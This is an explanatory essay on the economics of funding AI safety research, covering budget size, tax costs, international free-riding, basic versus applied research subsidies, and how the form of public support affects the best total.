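A rapid increase in research spending would also raise pay. Suppose a government spends $10 billion, of which $3 billion goes into higher pay for people already in the field and $7 billion buys additional research. The higher pay is a transfer to researchers, but the government still has to raise the money for it. If taxes do 30 cents of harm for each dollar raised, the programme costs society $7 billion for the research plus $3 billion for the harm from raising the full $10 billion. Each dollar's worth of research then costs society $1.43, instead of $1.30 if pay had not risen. Higher pay makes the programme less worthwhile, but by much less than if the money spent on it had been wasted.

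### Comparison with spending on other risks

Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He accepts that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Because the pandemic was short, the comparison supports spending 4% of one year's GDP in total, not 4% every year. Spread over ten years, that is 0.4% a year, close to the $100 billion in his slides.

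The $10 million figure may not apply to extinction. It comes from decisions about small risks, and people asked to give up more than a year's income might pay less for each percentage point of risk reduction. But adding up the value of individual lives leaves out what people would pay to protect their descendants or their culture, so it is hard to say whether the figure is too high or too low.

A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* raises a different objection. Some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the value Jones uses. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. For a donor who counts all lives equally, spending the same money on AI safety would do as much good only if it lowered the risk of extinction for the world's 8 billion people by 1 in 40,000.

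That is a demanding test for a donor, but governments don't apply it to road safety or clean air at home. They ask whether a measure is worth its cost to their own citizens, and spending on AI risk can meet that standard even if a charity abroad would save more lives. According to the comment, AI safety could still be a good investment if future generations are counted or if the best charities can expand only so far.

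Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner give a larger estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate existential risk from AI, even if its probability is near the low end of AI experts' estimates. But this is the value of removing the risk completely, which no research programme can guarantee.

### A global benefit and a national budget

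Research that makes extinction less likely protects every country, including those that pay nothing. Jones does not say which government would pay. If countries value safety in proportion to their income, the United States receives about a quarter of the benefit and Britain about 3%.

Suppose the first dollar of research is worth $20 to the world, and that this value halves with each additional $10 billion. The world should then spend about $43 billion, at which point another dollar is worth exactly $1. The United States would stop at about $23 billion if it counted only its own quarter of the benefit. Another dollar would then still be worth $4 to the world but only 12 cents to Britain, so Britain would add nothing. Britain would spend nothing even if the United States also spent nothing, because its share of the first dollar's benefit would be only 60 cents.

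The case for a large country to act alone holds even if other countries free-ride. Jones's figures for the value of life are American, so the benefit to Americans alone could justify American spending. The case is weaker for a smaller country unless it can do something unusually cheap or useful, or persuade others to share the cost. In a small example of cost-sharing, Canadian and Australian public bodies joined the British government in supporting the Alignment Project.

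The country that pays for safety research also gains when a foreign developer uses the results to prevent a disaster, whereas a government that subsidises its car industry may resent foreign firms that copy the designs. Developers may still ignore safety research if using it would slow them down. Jones suggests international agreements like those that limit nuclear weapons, according to Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school.

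### Basic or applied research

The benefit of a research budget also depends on the kind of research it supports. In *Basically Trapped*, the 3.64% welfare gain comes from spending 1% of GDP on subsidies for basic research. The same spending on applied research raises welfare by only 0.59%.

The model has a fixed number of skilled workers, and nearly all its firms do applied research. A subsidy for that research leads firms to compete for the same workers, so pay rises and fewer new firms enter. Annual economic growth increases only from 2.27% to 2.35%.

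A subsidy for basic research also raises pay, and it pushes some applied firms out of the market. But the share of active firms doing basic research rises from 0.3% to about 11%. A successful basic project raises a product's productivity by 21.9%, compared with 13.2% for an applied project. Applied firms benefit too, because the model assumes that:

gain from an applied project = *b* × 21.9% + (1 − *b*) × 13.2%

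When 11% of active firms do basic research (*b* = 11%), each successful applied project raises productivity by about 14.2% instead of 13.2%, and growth reaches 2.52% a year.

The paper calls this treatment of spillovers arbitrary. If each basic research firm counts 20 times as much in *b*, the same subsidy raises welfare by 18.32%. The number 20 was chosen at random, only to show that spillovers can be strong enough for the subsidy to benefit every type of firm. The paper's other inputs combine estimates from American firms in the 1980s and 1990s with estimates from French firms in the 2000s.

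The model measures productivity rather than avoided harm, so neither percentage applies to AI safety. The point about scarce workers is more useful. If few people can do safety research, a subsidy for work that companies already do may mostly raise their pay. A grant for exploratory work also competes for those people, but it moves some of them to research that companies neglect.

### Choosing a direction when harms are uncertain

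A government could also try to steer researchers towards designs that may be safer. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models a technology with two competing designs. Either design could be harmful, and people learn whether it is mainly by using it. A fixed number of scientists choose which design to work on.

Too many teams choose the leading design. Suppose 80 teams work on the leader, which has an 86% chance of a breakthrough worth £200 million, and 20 work on an alternative, which has a 39% chance of one worth £100 million. Teams working on the same design share the value of any breakthrough equally, so each can expect about £2.2 million from the leader or £2 million from the alternative. A team that switches to the leader might raise the leader's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points and lower the alternative's by 1.5. The switch would benefit the team but leave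 society with an expected loss of about £0.9 million.

This supports public grants for neglected approaches, though Gans finds that spreading researchers more evenly is not always the best protection against harm. Suppose each advance in a design adds 10 to its benefits, and the design turns out to cause harm of 13. After one advance it does more harm than good, but after two it is worth using. Developing the leading design further can therefore protect society just as well as developing an alternative. If each design has a 50% chance of being harmful, more diversity than the market provides is sure to be better only if the harm is at least 15.

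Gans also compares four ways to respond when a design proves harmful. Making users and developers liable for the harm does at least as well as a tax, which does at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on research does worst. Liability has the advantage of making firms consider uncertain harms before anyone knows whether they will occur.

These results suit harms that society can survive and pay for. Gans notes that the case for bans becomes stronger when the harm exceeds anything the technology could be worth. No court could collect damages after an extinction, and it would be too late to learn about the danger through use. He adds that research should have priority if it can reveal harms before people use a technology. That supports funding evaluations of AI systems before their release. The model does not include research that makes a harmful design safer, which is the aim of most alignment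 work.

### Why a total does not determine the form of support

Jones's model has a single decision-maker who both pays for safety and benefits from it. It leaves out companies that would have done the research anyway and teams deciding whether to enter the field, so its result would be the same whether the money went out as grants, tax credits or prizes.

The form of support affects how much risk each dollar removes, and therefore how much is worth spending. In the entry model, before counting the cost of raising taxes, the best budget was 400 for per-unit payments and 150 for equal grants, although the research was equally valuable in both cases. A government that based a budget of 400 on per-unit payments but spent it on equal grants would spend 250 too much.

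The best total for research spending includes both public and private money. Suppose that total is $100 billion a year and companies already spend $20 billion. The government then needs to raise total spending by $80 billion. If companies cut their own spending by 10 cents for each public dollar, this will take about $89 billion of public money. A form of support that displaces less private spending would need a smaller budget.

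How a government raises the money can also matter. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely when safety is harder to scale up than performance, so the tax could reduce the risk even before the government spent any of the revenue. When safety is easier to scale up, the same tax could increase the risk, and some of the research it funded would only offset the increase.
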